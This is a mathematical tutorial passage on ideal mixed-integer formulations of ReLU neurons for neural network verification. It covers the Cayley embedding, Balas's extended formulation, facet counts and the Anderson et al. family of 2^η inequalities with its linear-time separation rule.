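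Take the neuron from the previous section, with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and both inputs between 0 and 1. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ cuts one corner off the square. What remains is a pentagon on which the neuron outputs 0. In the coordinates $(x_1, x_2, y, z)$, its five labelled vertices are

$$(0,0,0,0), \quad (1,0,0,0), \quad (0,1,0,0), \quad (1,\tfrac12,0,0), \quad (\tfrac12,1,0,0).$$

The active piece is a triangle that rises to $y = \tfrac12$ at the input $(1,1)$:

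$$(1,\tfrac12,0,1), \quad (\tfrac12,1,0,1), \quad (1,1,\tfrac12,1).$$

The embedding is the convex hull of these eight points. The inputs $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$ appear in both lists because the pre-activation value is 0 there, so either phase is correct.

Without the labels, the convex hull of the graph has only six corners, since the duplicates merge. This hull also contains points off the graph, such as $x = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $y = \tfrac14$, and a solver given only this hull has no variable to branch on and no integrality condition to exclude them. In the embedding, this point occurs only with $z = \tfrac12$, so requiring $z$ to be an integer removes it.

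The labels also matter before branching. At the input $(1, 0)$, the embedding allows only $z = 0$, whereas the sharp formulation of the previous section allowed fractional values of $z$.

This is because every point of the embedding with $z = \tfrac12$ is the midpoint of a point in the pentagon and a point in the triangle. Points in the triangle have $x_2 \ge \tfrac12$ and points in the pentagon have $x_2 \ge 0$, so every midpoint has $x_2 \ge \tfrac14$. The input $(1, 0)$ is therefore impossible at $z = \tfrac12$. The same reasoning for any other value of $z$ gives $x_2 \ge \tfrac12 z$.

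### From polynomials to Minkowski sums

Mathematicians studied the embedding for these slices long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. *The Cayley Trick, Lifting Subdivisions and the Bohne-Dress Theorem on Zonotopal Tilings* (Huber, Rambau and Santos, 2000) proves that a slice of the Cayley embedding at fixed weights is the Minkowski sum of the pieces, each scaled by its weight. For the tetrahedron, the slice at $z = \tfrac12$ is the Minkowski sum of two line segments, each scaled to half its length, which is a parallelogram.

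The name comes from algebra. The Cayley trick of elimination theory turns a question about several polynomials into a question about one. Given polynomials $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the variables $t$, form

$$F(t, s) = s_1\, p_1(t) + s_2\, p_2(t)$$

with two new variables $s_1$ and $s_2$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i$, so the derivatives with respect to both new variables vanish exactly where the polynomials have a common root. The labels are already visible here. Each term of $p_1$ now carries the exponents $(1, 0)$ in the new variables, and each term of $p_2$ carries $(0, 1)$.

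In 1994, Bernd Sturmfels gave the Cayley trick a polyhedral form, which matches the ways of cutting a Minkowski sum into smaller Minkowski sums with the ways of cutting up the Cayley embedding. Huber and colleagues extended the match from a well-behaved class of subdivisions to all of them. According to Santos (2003), in *The Cayley Trick and Triangulations of Products of Simplices*, the original purpose was to compute subdivisions of Minkowski sums using the better-developed theory and software for triangulations. Santos does the reverse, using flat pictures of tilings to study high-dimensional triangulations.

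Nothing above involves integer variables. Vielma treated the label as a 0-1 decision variable, which turns a geometric object into a formulation that a solver can use.

### Other labels, other sizes

Vielma also allows any distinct 0-1 vectors as labels, not only unit vectors, and the resulting *embedding formulation* is again ideal. *A geometric way to build strong mixed-integer programming formulations* (2018) more generally allows integer labels, provided that no label is a weighted average of the others and the convex hull of the labels contains no other integer points.

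Poorly chosen labels can let a solver mix pieces instead of choosing one. With the labels 0, 1 and 2, a solver could set $z = 1$ and mix the pieces labelled 0 and 2 in equal parts. With only the labels 0 and 2, the unused integer $z = 1$ allows the same mixture. *A mixed-integer branching approach for very small formulations of disjunctive constraints* (2017) allows unused integers and has the solver branch so that $z$ can take only the actual labels.

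For a ReLU, which has two pieces, the choice of labels makes no difference. Any two distinct labels are the ends of a line segment, so all the embeddings are the same up to a change of coordinates. For functions with more pieces, the choice can greatly change the number of inequalities.

Vielma's main example is a function of one variable with $n$ linear segments. Weights on the $n + 1$ breakpoints describe a point on its graph. At most two weights may be nonzero, and they must be on neighbouring breakpoints. Besides simple bounds on the weights, unit-vector labels require $2(n-1)$ inequalities. A *Gray code*, which numbers the segments in binary so that neighbouring labels differ in one bit, requires only $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$. With 64 segments, unit-vector labels require 126 inequalities and the Gray code requires 12. Vielma proves that no choice of 0-1 labels requires fewer inequalities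 than the Gray code.

Short labels do not guarantee a small formulation. For 64 six-bit labels in an order other than the Gray code, the general upper bound on the number of inequalities is about 14 million. Vielma computed the formulation sizes for all 40,320 orders with 8 segments and for random samples of orders with 16, 32 and 64 segments. Typical sizes were much closer to the upper bound than to the size with the Gray code, and a random order often gave a larger formulation than unit vectors did.

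The gap is larger still for functions of two variables. For an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each cut into two triangles in an alternating pattern called the union jack, Vielma's formulas give 12,955 inequalities in total with unit vectors and 97 with well-chosen binary labels. But with binary labels, one can no longer tell from a single 0-1 variable whether a particular piece is in use.

### Balas's extended formulation

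Step 3 of the construction is to take a convex hull, but a solver must be given a list of inequalities. Egon Balas found a way to write down such a list without computing the hull, though his method adds extra variables.

Any point of the embedding is a weighted average with weight $z_k$ on some point $(x^k, f^k(x^k), e^k)$ of piece $k$. Written out, this gives

$$x = \sum_k z_k x^k, \qquad y = \sum_k z_k\,(w^k \cdot x^k + b^k).$$

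The products $z_k x^k$ are not linear when both factors are variables. Balas's step is to make each product a variable of its own, $\tilde{x}^k = z_k x^k$. If the inequalities $A^k x \le c^k$ describe the region $D_k$, multiplying them by $z_k$ gives $A^k \tilde{x}^k \le c^k z_k$. Now everything is linear:

$$x = \sum_k \tilde{x}^k, \quad y = \sum_k (w^k \cdot \tilde{x}^k + b^k z_k), \quad A^k \tilde{x}^k \le c^k z_k, \quad \sum_k z_k = 1, \quad z \ge 0.$$

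The substitution loses no information. If $z_k > 0$, dividing $\tilde{x}^k$ by $z_k$ recovers a point of $D_k$. If $z_k = 0$, the inequalities become $A^k \tilde{x}^k \le 0$, and because $D_k$ is bounded, the only solution is $\tilde{x}^k = 0$. Dropping the coordinates $\tilde{x}^k$ therefore leaves exactly the Cayley embedding. Vielma (2017), in *Small and Strong Formulations for Unions of Convex Sets from the Cayley Embedding*, proves that this also holds for convex pieces with curved boundaries.

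For piecewise-linear functions, the usual name of this extended formulation is *multiple choice*. For a ReLU on the box $[L, U]$, with a copy $x^0$ of the input for the inactive piece and a copy $x^1$ for the active one, it reads

$$x = x^0 + x^1, \qquad w \cdot x^0 + b(1-z) \le 0, \qquad y = w \cdot x^1 + bz \ge 0,$$

$$L(1-z) \le x^0 \le U(1-z), \qquad Lz \le x^1 \le Uz.$$

For the two-input neuron, big-M wrongly allowed the point $x = (1,0)$, $y = 0.25$, $z = 0.5$. Here the bounds limit every coordinate of both copies to between 0 and 0.5. The copies must add up to $(1, 0)$, so both equal $(0.5, 0)$. The output would then be $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, which violates $y \ge 0$, so the point is infeasible.

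The trouble is the number of variables. The equation $x = x^0 + x^1$ makes one of the copies unnecessary, but every neuron still needs the other one. Let $m_0$ be the number of network inputs and $m_i$ the number of neurons in layer $i$. Anderson and colleagues count

$$m_0 + \sum_i (m_{i-1} + 1)\, m_i$$

continuous variables for the whole network, against $m_0 + \sum_i m_i$ with big-M. For 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, that comes to 89,384 variables instead of 984. The number of 0-1 variables is 200 in both cases.

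Practitioners also widely believe that the formulation solves more slowly than its size would suggest, a belief that both Anderson and colleagues and Vielma's 2017 paper describe as folklore. The suspected cause is degeneracy, which the block of constraints around each copy may produce. In a degenerate problem, many combinations of constraints define the same corner, and the simplex method can go through several of them without improving its solution. Anderson and colleagues call this explanation likely, and they also found the extended formulation slow in their own experiments.

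### Removing the copies

We now want to remove the extended formulation's extra variables without losing its strength. For fixed $x$ and $z$, the copies can still vary because there may be many ways to split $x$ among the pieces. Each split gives a value of $y$. The possible splits form a convex set on which $y$ is linear, so the values of $y$ fill an interval, and the copies matter only through its two endpoints.

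The upper end is the value of a linear program,

$$\overline{g}(x, z) = \max \Big\{ \sum_k (w^k \cdot \tilde{x}^k + b^k z_k) \;:\; x = \sum_k \tilde{x}^k, \;\; \tilde{x}^k \in z_k D_k \text{ for all } k \Big\},$$

where $z_k D_k$ is the region $D_k$ scaled by $z_k$. The lower end $\underline{g}(x, z)$ is the minimum over the same splits. Anderson and colleagues prove (their Proposition 3) that the Cayley embedding consists of exactly the points with

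$$\underline{g}(x, z) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \overline{g}(x, z),$$

with $x$ in $D$ and $z$ a vector of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Where no split exists, the maximum is $-\infty$ and no $y$ is allowed.

For the two-input neuron, let $x = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $z = 0.5$. Then $x$ must be the midpoint of a point $p$ in the active triangle and a point $q$ in the inactive pentagon, so $p + q = (1.6, 0.8)$. The output at $p$ increases with both of its coordinates. The first is at most 1, and the second is at most 0.8 because $q$ has no negative coordinates. The best choice is therefore $p = (1, 0.8)$ and $q = (0.6, 0)$. The neuron outputs 0.3 at $p$ and 0 at $q$, so $\overline{g} = 0.15$. The big-M relaxation allows $y = 0.25$ at the same $x$ and $z$.

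### One inequality for each slope

The function $\overline{g}$ is still the value of an optimisation problem, and a solver cannot take $y \le \overline{g}(x, z)$ as a constraint in that form. Lagrangian duality turns it into linear inequalities. The idea is to drop the requirement that the points $x^k$ average to $x$ and to charge for any deviation at a price of $\alpha_i$ per unit in coordinate $i$. Let $\alpha$ be any vector with one entry per input. Because the points do average to $x$,

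$$y = \sum_k z_k (w^k \cdot x^k + b^k) = \alpha \cdot x + \sum_k z_k \big( (w^k - \alpha) \cdot x^k + b^k \big).$$

On the right, each $x^k$ now appears in a term of its own. Replacing each term by the largest value it can take gives an inequality that holds on the whole embedding:

$$y \;\le\; \alpha \cdot x + \sum_k \Big( \max_{x^k \in D_k} (w^k - \alpha) \cdot x^k + b^k \Big) z_k .$$

There is one such inequality for each $\alpha$. The smallest of these upper bounds equals $\overline{g}(x, z)$ by strong duality for linear programs, so imposing all of them is equivalent to imposing the upper bound $\overline{g}(x, z)$ itself. The lower bounds have the same form with minima in place of maxima. This is Proposition 4 of Anderson and colleagues.

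Geometrically, $\alpha$ is the slope of a plane above the graph. Lowering a plane of that slope until it touches a given piece determines a height for that piece. The inequality averages these heights with the weights $z_k$.

Try the slope $\alpha = (0, 1)$ on the two-input neuron. Over the inactive pentagon, the lowest plane is $y = x_2$, which touches the pentagon where $x_2 = 0$. Over the active triangle, the plane can come down to $y = x_2 - \tfrac12$, since $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 \le x_2 - 0.5$, with equality at $x_1 = 1$. The resulting inequality is

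$$y \le x_2 - \tfrac12 z.$$

At $x = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $z = 0.5$, it gives $y \le 0.15$, the value of $\overline{g}$ found above. An inequality for the unlabelled hull must use one plane for both pieces, and the tightest one with this slope is $y \le x_2$.

The slopes $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ give the two big-M bounds, $y \le \tfrac12 z$ and $y \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5z$, so big-M contains only these two members of the family. Adding $y \le \tfrac12 z$ to the new inequality cancels $z$ and gives $y \le \tfrac12 x_2$, which cut off big-M's false point in the previous section.

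Most slopes are unnecessary. For example, the inequality for $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is the average of those for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Since the embedding is a polyhedron, finitely many inequalities suffice, but the general result does not identify them. A solver can instead search for the slope that gives the smallest right-hand side at its current point. A subgradient method can solve this convex minimisation problem in $\alpha$ by repeatedly stepping in a direction computed from the current maxima. Every $\alpha$ it tries gives a valid inequality, so the search can stop early.

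The minimisation has no solution if the current $x$ and $z$ are incompatible. For example, at $x = (1, 0)$ and $z = \tfrac12$, the slope $(0, t)$ with $t \ge 1$ gives the inequality $y \le t\,(x_2 - \tfrac12 z) = -t/4$, and the right-hand side falls without limit as $t$ grows. Anderson and colleagues warn of numerical trouble in such cases. The remedy is to add a constraint on $x$ and $z$ alone, which in this example is the inequality $x_2 \ge \tfrac12 z$ already derived from the slice argument.

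Each step of the search must also maximise over the regions $D_k$. Even if $D$ is a box, $D_k$ is a box with parts cut away, and maximising over it can require solving a linear program. For the ReLU, one can replace $D_k$ with the whole box and the formulation stays ideal, which is why its inequalities have a closed form.

### How many facets an embedding can need

Projecting out the copies can produce a very large number of inequalities. For example, the hull of a triangle and an upside-down copy of it in a parallel plane is an octahedron, which has eight facets even though each triangle has only three sides. In $d$ dimensions, the same construction joins two simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, into a polytope with $2^d$ facets.

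Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza (2017) show in *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal* that the number of facets can grow even faster. For every even $d$, they construct two $d$-dimensional polytopes that have $d^2$ facets each and a Cayley embedding with at least $(2d)^{d/2}$ facets. For $d = 10$, each polytope has 100 facets and the embedding has at least 3.2 million.

Their proof starts from a description of the facets. Apart from the two labelled polytopes themselves, every facet of the embedding joins a face of one polytope to a face of the other. Two such faces form a facet exactly when there is a single linear function, unique up to scaling, whose maximum over each polytope is attained on precisely the chosen face. For example, the inequality $y \le x_2 - \tfrac12 z$ defines the facet that joins the bottom edge of the pentagon to the edge $x_1 = 1$ of the triangle.

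To get many such pairs, Conforti and colleagues take a polytope with $d^2$ facets in which any $d/2$ facets meet in a distinct face. They divide the facets into $d/2$ colours, with $2d$ facets of each colour. Choosing one facet of each colour determines a face, so there are $(2d)^{d/2}$ such faces. The other polytope is a copy with slightly tilted facets. They choose the tilts, which depend only on colour, so that each of these faces shares exactly one direction with its counterpart in the copy. Every choice therefore yields a different facet.

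Extra variables can reduce the number of inequalities, because a polytope with few facets can have a projection with many. Each facet of the projection comes from a face of the larger polytope. With $m$ extra variables and $F$ facets, the larger polytope has at most $(F+1)^{m+1}$ faces of high enough dimension to project to facets. If $F$ grows only polynomially in $d$, producing $(2d)^{d/2}$ facets therefore requires a number of extra variables at least proportional to $d$. Balas's formulation uses $d + 1$, so in general this number can be reduced by at most a constant factor. Conforti and colleagues prove that even approximating the hull to within a fixed relative error still requires a number of extra variables that grows at least in proportion to $d / \log d$.

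These are worst cases, and particular unions can need far fewer inequalities. Vielma's 2017 paper shows that if all the pieces are shifted and scaled copies of one polytope, the embedding needs no more inequalities than that polytope, apart from the conditions on $z$. Facets of particular embeddings remain a research topic, as in *On the facets of the Cayley polytope of Stanley's triangulation* (2026).

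Anderson and colleagues show that the ReLU's embedding over a box with $\eta$ inputs has exponentially many facets in $\eta$. By the counting argument above, any description of it with only polynomially many inequalities needs a number of extra variables at least proportional to $\eta / \log \eta$. But a solver can start without the full list of inequalities and add them when its current point violates them. For the ReLU, it can find a violated inequality in time proportional to $\eta$.

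## The ideal formulation of a ReLU neuron

The dual description in the previous section has infinitely many inequalities, one for every slope $\alpha$. For a ReLU with $\eta$ inputs on a box domain, $2^\eta$ of them are enough, and they have a simple closed form. Anderson and colleagues first presented the result at a conference in 2019, and their longer paper derives it again from the dual description.

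For each input $i$, let $\breve L_i$ be the end of its interval at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest, and $\breve U_i$ the end at which it is largest. These are $L_i$ and $U_i$ if $w_i$ is positive, and are swapped if $w_i$ is negative. The smallest and largest pre-activation values on the box are then $M^- = w \cdot \breve L + b$ and $M^+ = w \cdot \breve U + b$.

The ideal formulation consists of one upper bound on $y$ for each subset $I$ of the inputs,

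$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i \big(x_i - \breve L_i (1-z)\big) + \Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i \breve U_i\Big) z \qquad \text{for every } I \subseteq \{1, \ldots, \eta\},$$

together with

$$y \ge w \cdot x + b, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad L \le x \le U, \qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

It has the same variables as big-M: the inputs, the output and a single 0-1 variable.

Each of these inequalities is valid. At $z = 0$, the right-hand side is $\sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - \breve L_i)$, which is never negative, so an output of 0 satisfies the inequality. At $z = 1$, the right-hand side is the pre-activation value with every input outside $I$ set to whichever of its bounds makes that value largest, so it is at least $f(x)$.

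If $I$ is empty, the right-hand side is $M^+ z$. If $I$ contains every input, it is $f(x) - M^-(1-z)$. These are the two upper bounds of the big-M formulation, so the ideal formulation is big-M plus $2^\eta - 2$ further inequalities. It is not trivial to prove that no more are needed.

### Why the whole box is enough

In the dual description, each maximum runs over the region where one piece is active. Anderson and colleagues show that with only two pieces, each maximum can run over the whole box instead without weakening the formulation.

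A point of the Cayley embedding with label $z$ is a weighted average of a point from each piece. Its input is $x = z\,p + (1-z)\,q$, where $p$ is the input for the active piece and $q$ is the input for the inactive one. Its output is $y = z f(p)$, because the inactive piece contributes 0. The two inputs must satisfy $f(p) \ge 0$ and $f(q) \le 0$.

Suppose $z$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The first requirement is then the same as $y \ge 0$. For the second, note that $f$ is affine, so

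$$f(x) = z f(p) + (1-z) f(q) = y + (1-z) f(q),$$

and $f(q) \le 0$ is the same as $y \ge f(x)$. So the two region constraints are really two lower bounds on the output, and the formulation already contains both. Now let $p$ and $q$ range over the whole box and choose the pair with the largest $y$. If this $y$ is at least 0 and at least $f(x)$, the pair respects the regions after all, and the upper limit on $y$ is the same as before. If it isn't, no $y$ is feasible at this $x$ and $z$, which is also correct. This is the content of their Lemma 2.

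Lemma 1 states that wherever the embedding contains a point with the given $x$ and $z$, the smallest allowed $y$ is exactly $\max\{0, f(x)\}$. We have just seen that no split gives a lower $y$, so it remains to find one that reaches this value. Suppose first that $f(x) \ge 0$. The segment from $q$ to $p$ passes through $x$, and $f$ is zero somewhere between $q$ and $x$. We can move $q$ to that point and move $p$ towards $x$ so that the weighted average stays the same. The new $p$ lies between $x$ and the old $p$, so it is still in the active region. Since $f(q)$ is now 0, the equation above gives $y = f(x)$. When $f(x) \le 0$, the same argument with $p$ moved to the point where $f$ is zero gives $y = 0$.

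The argument works for the maximum of any two affine functions on any bounded polyhedron. It fails with three, because requiring $y$ to be at least the value of one function at $x$ then constrains only the sum of the other two pieces' contributions, so one piece can violate its region constraint while the other offsets the violation.

### From slopes to subsets

With the whole box in place of the regions, the inequality for slope $\alpha$ separates into one term per input:

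$$y \;\le\; bz + \sum_i \Big( \alpha_i x_i + z \max_{L_i \le s \le U_i} (w_i - \alpha_i)\, s + (1-z) \max_{L_i \le t \le U_i} (-\alpha_i\, t) \Big).$$

At a given $x$ and $z$, the strongest inequality has the smallest right-hand side. Each $\alpha_i$ appears only in its own term, so we can choose each one separately.

Take a positive weight $w_i$ and let $\alpha_i$ increase from far below zero. Each maximum sits at $U_i$ as long as the coefficient in front of it is positive and jumps to $L_i$ when the coefficient turns negative. The jumps happen at $\alpha_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i = w_i$, so the term is piecewise linear in $\alpha_i$ with these two breakpoints:

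| Range of $\alpha_i$ | Where the two maxima sit | Rate of change of the term |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | both at $U_i$ | $x_i - U_i$, never positive |
| between 0 and $w_i$ | active at $U_i$, inactive at $L_i$ | $x_i - L_i(1-z) - U_i z$, either sign |
| above $w_i$ | both at $L_i$ | $x_i - L_i$, never negative |

The term never increases before the first breakpoint and never decreases after the second, so its minimum is at one of these breakpoints, depending on the sign in the middle row. The term equals $w_i U_i z$ at $\alpha_i = 0$ and $w_i (x_i - L_i(1-z))$ at $\alpha_i = w_i$. For a negative weight, the same calculation holds with the ends of the interval exchanged.

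So for each input we choose between two expressions. Let $I$ be the set of inputs for which we choose $\alpha_i = w_i$. Summing the terms gives the inequality for $I$ stated above. At every $x$ and $z$, some choice of this kind attains the minimum, so all other slopes are redundant.

(The longer paper takes a detour here. It treats the choice as a transportation problem, in which each input is a small shipment to be divided between the pieces. With two pieces this becomes a fractional knapsack problem, which a greedy rule solves. The detour pays off for neurons with more pieces.)

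### A sum of minima

A change of scale makes the difference from big-M easier to see. Let $\lambda_i$ be the position of $x_i$ between its least and most favourable ends, so that $\lambda_i = 0$ at $\breve L_i$ and $\lambda_i = 1$ at $\breve U_i$. Let $\omega_i = |w_i|(U_i - L_i)$ be the largest change that input $i$ can cause in the pre-activation value. Then $f(x) = M^- + \sum_i \omega_i \lambda_i$. (Tjandraatmadja and colleagues rescale the inputs in the same way in one of their proofs.) All $2^\eta$ upper bounds together now say

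$$y \;\le\; M^- z + \sum_i \omega_i \min\{\lambda_i,\, z\},$$

whereas the two big-M bounds say

$$y \;\le\; M^- z + \min\Big\{ \sum_i \omega_i \lambda_i,\; \sum_i \omega_i z \Big\}.$$

Big-M takes the smaller of two totals, while the ideal formulation takes the smaller term for each input separately. The two give the same result when all the positions $\lambda_i$ lie on the same side of $z$. This is always true with a single input, so big-M was already ideal in that case. The gap is large when some inputs are near their favourable ends and others are near their unfavourable ones.

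The earlier example with an arbitrarily large gap was of this kind. It had $f(x) = \sum_i x_i$ on the box $[-\gamma, \gamma]^\eta$ and the input $\hat x = (\gamma, -\gamma, \ldots, \gamma, -\gamma)$, where big-M allowed an output of $\tfrac12 \gamma\eta$ in place of 0. Let $I$ contain the even-numbered inputs. The coefficients of $z$ cancel, and the inequality becomes

$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \text{ even}} (x_i + \gamma).$$

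At $\hat x$ its right-hand side is 0, whatever the value of $z$. One inequality therefore removes the whole error at this input.

### Every inequality is a facet

One might hope that most of the $2^\eta$ inequalities are redundant and that a short list would do. Anderson and colleagues prove that each one defines a facet, provided that the neuron is not stable and that $I$ contains only inputs with nonzero weights. (An input with weight zero contributes nothing, so adding it to $I$ merely produces a duplicate.)

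The relaxation has $\eta + 2$ dimensions, one for each input plus $y$ and $z$. To show that an inequality defines a facet, one has to find $\eta + 2$ feasible points that satisfy it with equality and do not all lie in a common flat set of lower dimension than a facet. Start with the two extreme corners of the box:

$$(\breve L,\, 0,\, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\breve U,\, f(\breve U),\, 1).$$

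Both corners satisfy every inequality of the family with equality. At $z = 0$, the inequality for $I$ stays tight as long as the inputs in $I$ remain at $\breve L_i$, so we can move each input outside $I$ slightly away from the first corner, which gives $\eta - |I|$ more points. At $z = 1$, it stays tight as long as the inputs outside $I$ remain at $\breve U_i$, so we can move each input in $I$ slightly away from the second corner, which gives another $|I|$ points and a total of $\eta + 2$. Each of these moves changes a different input, and only the step between the two corners changes $z$, so the points are affinely independent.

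Because the neuron is unstable, $f(\breve L) = M^- < 0$ and $M^+ > 0$. The neuron therefore stays inactive after a small enough move from the first corner and active after a small enough move from the second.

Geometrically, the facet joins a face of the inactive piece to a face of the active one. In the first, the inputs in $I$ are at their unfavourable ends. In the second, the inputs outside $I$ are at their favourable ends. (A sentence in the main text of the conference paper exchanges the two sets of inputs, but the proof in its appendix has them right.)

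For the two-input neuron with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ on the unit square, the four subsets give

$$y \le 0.5z, \qquad y \le x_1 - 0.5z, \qquad y \le x_2 - 0.5z, \qquad y \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5z.$$

The first and last are the big-M bounds, and the third is the inequality from the slope $(0, 1)$ in the previous section. Adding $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ completes the list, since the other bounds follow from these. For instance, $0 \le y \le x_1 - 0.5z$ and $0 \le y \le 0.5z$ imply $x_1 \ge 0$ and $z \ge 0$. So the embedding of this neuron, which has eight corners, also has eight facets.

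Eight inequalities are easy to handle, but the number grows quickly with the number of inputs. A convolutional neuron that reads a 4 × 4 patch of a greyscale image has 16 inputs and up to 65,536 inequalities in the family. A neuron with 100 inputs can have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Since all of them are facets, a complete description in these variables must include every one.

### The proof by elimination

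The conference paper derives the same family of inequalities without the dual description. It starts from the extended formulation and removes the copies $x^0$ and $x^1$ of the inputs by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. This method removes a variable from a system of inequalities by requiring every lower limit on it to be at most every upper limit. The resulting inequalities describe the projection exactly.

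Suppose all weights are positive, and substitute $x^1 = x - x^0$. The output is then

$$y = w \cdot (x - x^0) + bz,$$

which is largest when $x^0$ is smallest. Each coordinate $x^0_i$ has two lower limits. It must be at least $L_i(1-z)$, its own bound, and at least $x_i - U_i z$, because otherwise the other copy would be too large. Eliminating $x^0_i$ therefore turns each upper bound on $y$ into two. After $\eta$ eliminations there are $2^\eta$ of them, and they are the inequalities for the subsets $I$.

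Elimination also produces $2^\eta$ lower bounds on $y$, which turn out to be redundant. The one for subset $I$ reads

$$y \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - U_i) + c\,z,$$

where $c$ is the value of $f$ at the corner of the box with the inputs in $I$ at their upper bounds and the others at their lower bounds. If $c$ is negative, the right-hand side is at most 0, so $y \ge 0$ implies the inequality. If not, the right-hand side is largest at $z = 1$. There it equals $f$ with the inputs outside $I$ lowered to their lower bounds, which is at most $f(x)$, so $y \ge f(x)$ implies it.

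Since removing the copies leaves exactly the Cayley embedding, the result is ideal.

It also has the same weakness as the extended formulation in a full network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the relaxation can then mix activation patterns that no single input produces.

### Separation in linear time

Given a solver's current point $(\hat x, \hat y, \hat z)$ in the relaxation, the separation rule is:

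1. Put input $i$ into $I$ if $w_i \hat x_i < w_i \big(\breve L_i (1 - \hat z) + \breve U_i \hat z\big)$. In the rescaled form, this means that the position $\lambda_i$ is less than $\hat z$.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the inequality for this $I$.
3. If $\hat y$ is larger, return the inequality. Otherwise, report that the point violates no inequality in the family.

All the inequalities have the same left-hand side, $y$, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. That right-hand side is a sum in which each input contributes one of two numbers, and the choice for one input does not affect the numbers available for another. Taking the smaller number for every input therefore gives the smallest of all $2^\eta$ sums. For 100 inputs, this takes 100 comparisons and then adding the results. If $\hat y$ is below the smallest right-hand side, it is below all of them, so the negative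 answer in step 3 is as reliable as the positive one.

("Most violated" refers to the difference between the two sides. Measured by the distance from the point to the inequality's boundary, a different member of the family might come first, since the coefficients of $x$ and $z$ vary with $I$.)

The rule also suits hardware that processes whole arrays at once. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* represents the subsets for a layer as a mask, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer's weight matrix. Each row gives the subset for one neuron, and the same comparison determines every entry.

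### The rule on two small neurons

Big-M wrongly allowed the point $\hat x = (1, 0)$, $\hat y = 0.25$, $\hat z = 0.5$ for the neuron with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$. Both inputs range from 0 to 1 and both weights are 1, so the threshold in step 1 is 0.5 for each. Only the second input is below the threshold, so the rule selects $I = \{2\}$, whose inequality is $y \le x_2 - 0.5z$. The point violates this inequality by 0.5, because the right-hand side is $-0.25$ and $\hat y$ is $0.25$.

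The upper bound on $y$ is negative, but $y$ cannot be negative, so no value of $y$ would repair the point. At the input $(1, 0)$, the new inequality becomes $y \le -0.5z$. Since $y \ge 0$, this forces both $y = 0$ and $z = 0$, so a single cut corrects both the output and the phase. The mirror-image point, with $x = (0, 1)$, needs the inequality for $I = \{1\}$.

Eliminating $z$ from the four inequalities recovers the hull of the graph. The first gives a lower limit, $z \ge 2y$. The others give the upper limits

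$$z \le 2(x_1 - y), \qquad z \le 2(x_2 - y), \qquad z \le \tfrac23 (x_1 + x_2 - y).$$

The lower limit must be at most each upper limit, which gives $y \le 0.5\,x_1$, $y \le 0.5\,x_2$ and $y \le \tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$. The first two imply the third, which is the triangle relaxation's bound, and the limits $0 \le z \le 1$ add nothing new. The upper side of the hull is therefore $y \le 0.5\,x_1$ and $y \le 0.5\,x_2$, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also found for this neuron.

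A negative weight changes only which end of the interval counts as favourable. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$ with three inputs between 0 and 1, so that $M^- = -2$ and $M^+ = 2$. The point $x = (0.2,\, 0.1,\, 0.9)$, $y = 1$, $z = 0.5$ satisfies the big-M constraints, although the neuron's output at this input is 0.2. The second input has a negative weight, so its favourable end is 0 and its position is $\lambda_2 = 0.9$. The three positions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and only the first is less than $z$. For $I = \{1\}$, the coefficient of $z$ is $-1 + 0 + 1 = 0$, and the inequality is $y \le 2x_1$, which lowers the limit on the output from 1 to 0.4.

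### What the formulation assumes

The inputs must be bounded. Every inequality in the family uses either $\breve L_i$ or $\breve U_i$ for each input with a nonzero weight. If one such input has neither bound, no inequality in the family has finite coefficients, and nothing limits $y$ from above. If it lacks only one bound, half of the inequalities still have finite coefficients. Anderson and colleagues consider input bounds natural in verification, where the allowed inputs usually form a small box, and essential for useful dual bounds.

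The bounds must also be valid, meaning that they contain every value the neuron's inputs can take when the network runs on an allowed input. If we wrongly assumed that $x_2 \le 0.8$ in the two-input neuron, $M^+$ would be 0.3, and the inequality $y \le 0.3z$ would exclude the true output of 0.5 at $(1, 1)$.

The family derives its limits on the pre-activation value from the box alone, but in deeper layers a verifier often has tighter limits. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* notes that leaving these out can make the supposedly tighter relaxation looser than big-M.

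In the toy network from the first section, for example, the hidden neurons $a$ and $b$ each range from 0 to 4, and the triangle relaxation already proves that $a + b \le 4$. If we add a neuron that computes $\max\{0,\, a + b - 3\}$, its pre-activation value could reach 5 on the box, and the ideal formulation allows an output of 2.5 at $a = b = 2$ with $z = 0.5$. But because $a + b \le 4$, the pre-activation value is at most 1. The big-M formulation with 1 as its upper bound includes the inequality $y \le z$, which limits the output to 1.

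The paper combines the big-M inequalities, which use the best known pre-activation bounds, with the inequalities for all the other subsets. All of these inequalities are valid, so the combined formulation is at least as tight as either set alone. But the pre-activation bounds exclude parts of the input box, so the proof that the formulation is ideal for a box no longer applies.

Finally, the neuron should not be stable. If it is, the inequalities are still valid, but most of them are redundant. For example, if the bias of the two-input neuron were $-2.5$, the neuron would never be active. The inequality for the empty set would be $y \le -0.5z$, which together with $y \ge 0$ forces $y = z = 0$ and makes the other three unnecessary. Computing $M^-$ and $M^+$ takes time proportional to $\eta$ and shows whether the neuron is stable on the box. Anderson and colleagues check this before solving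 and replace each stable neuron with the linear function it computes.

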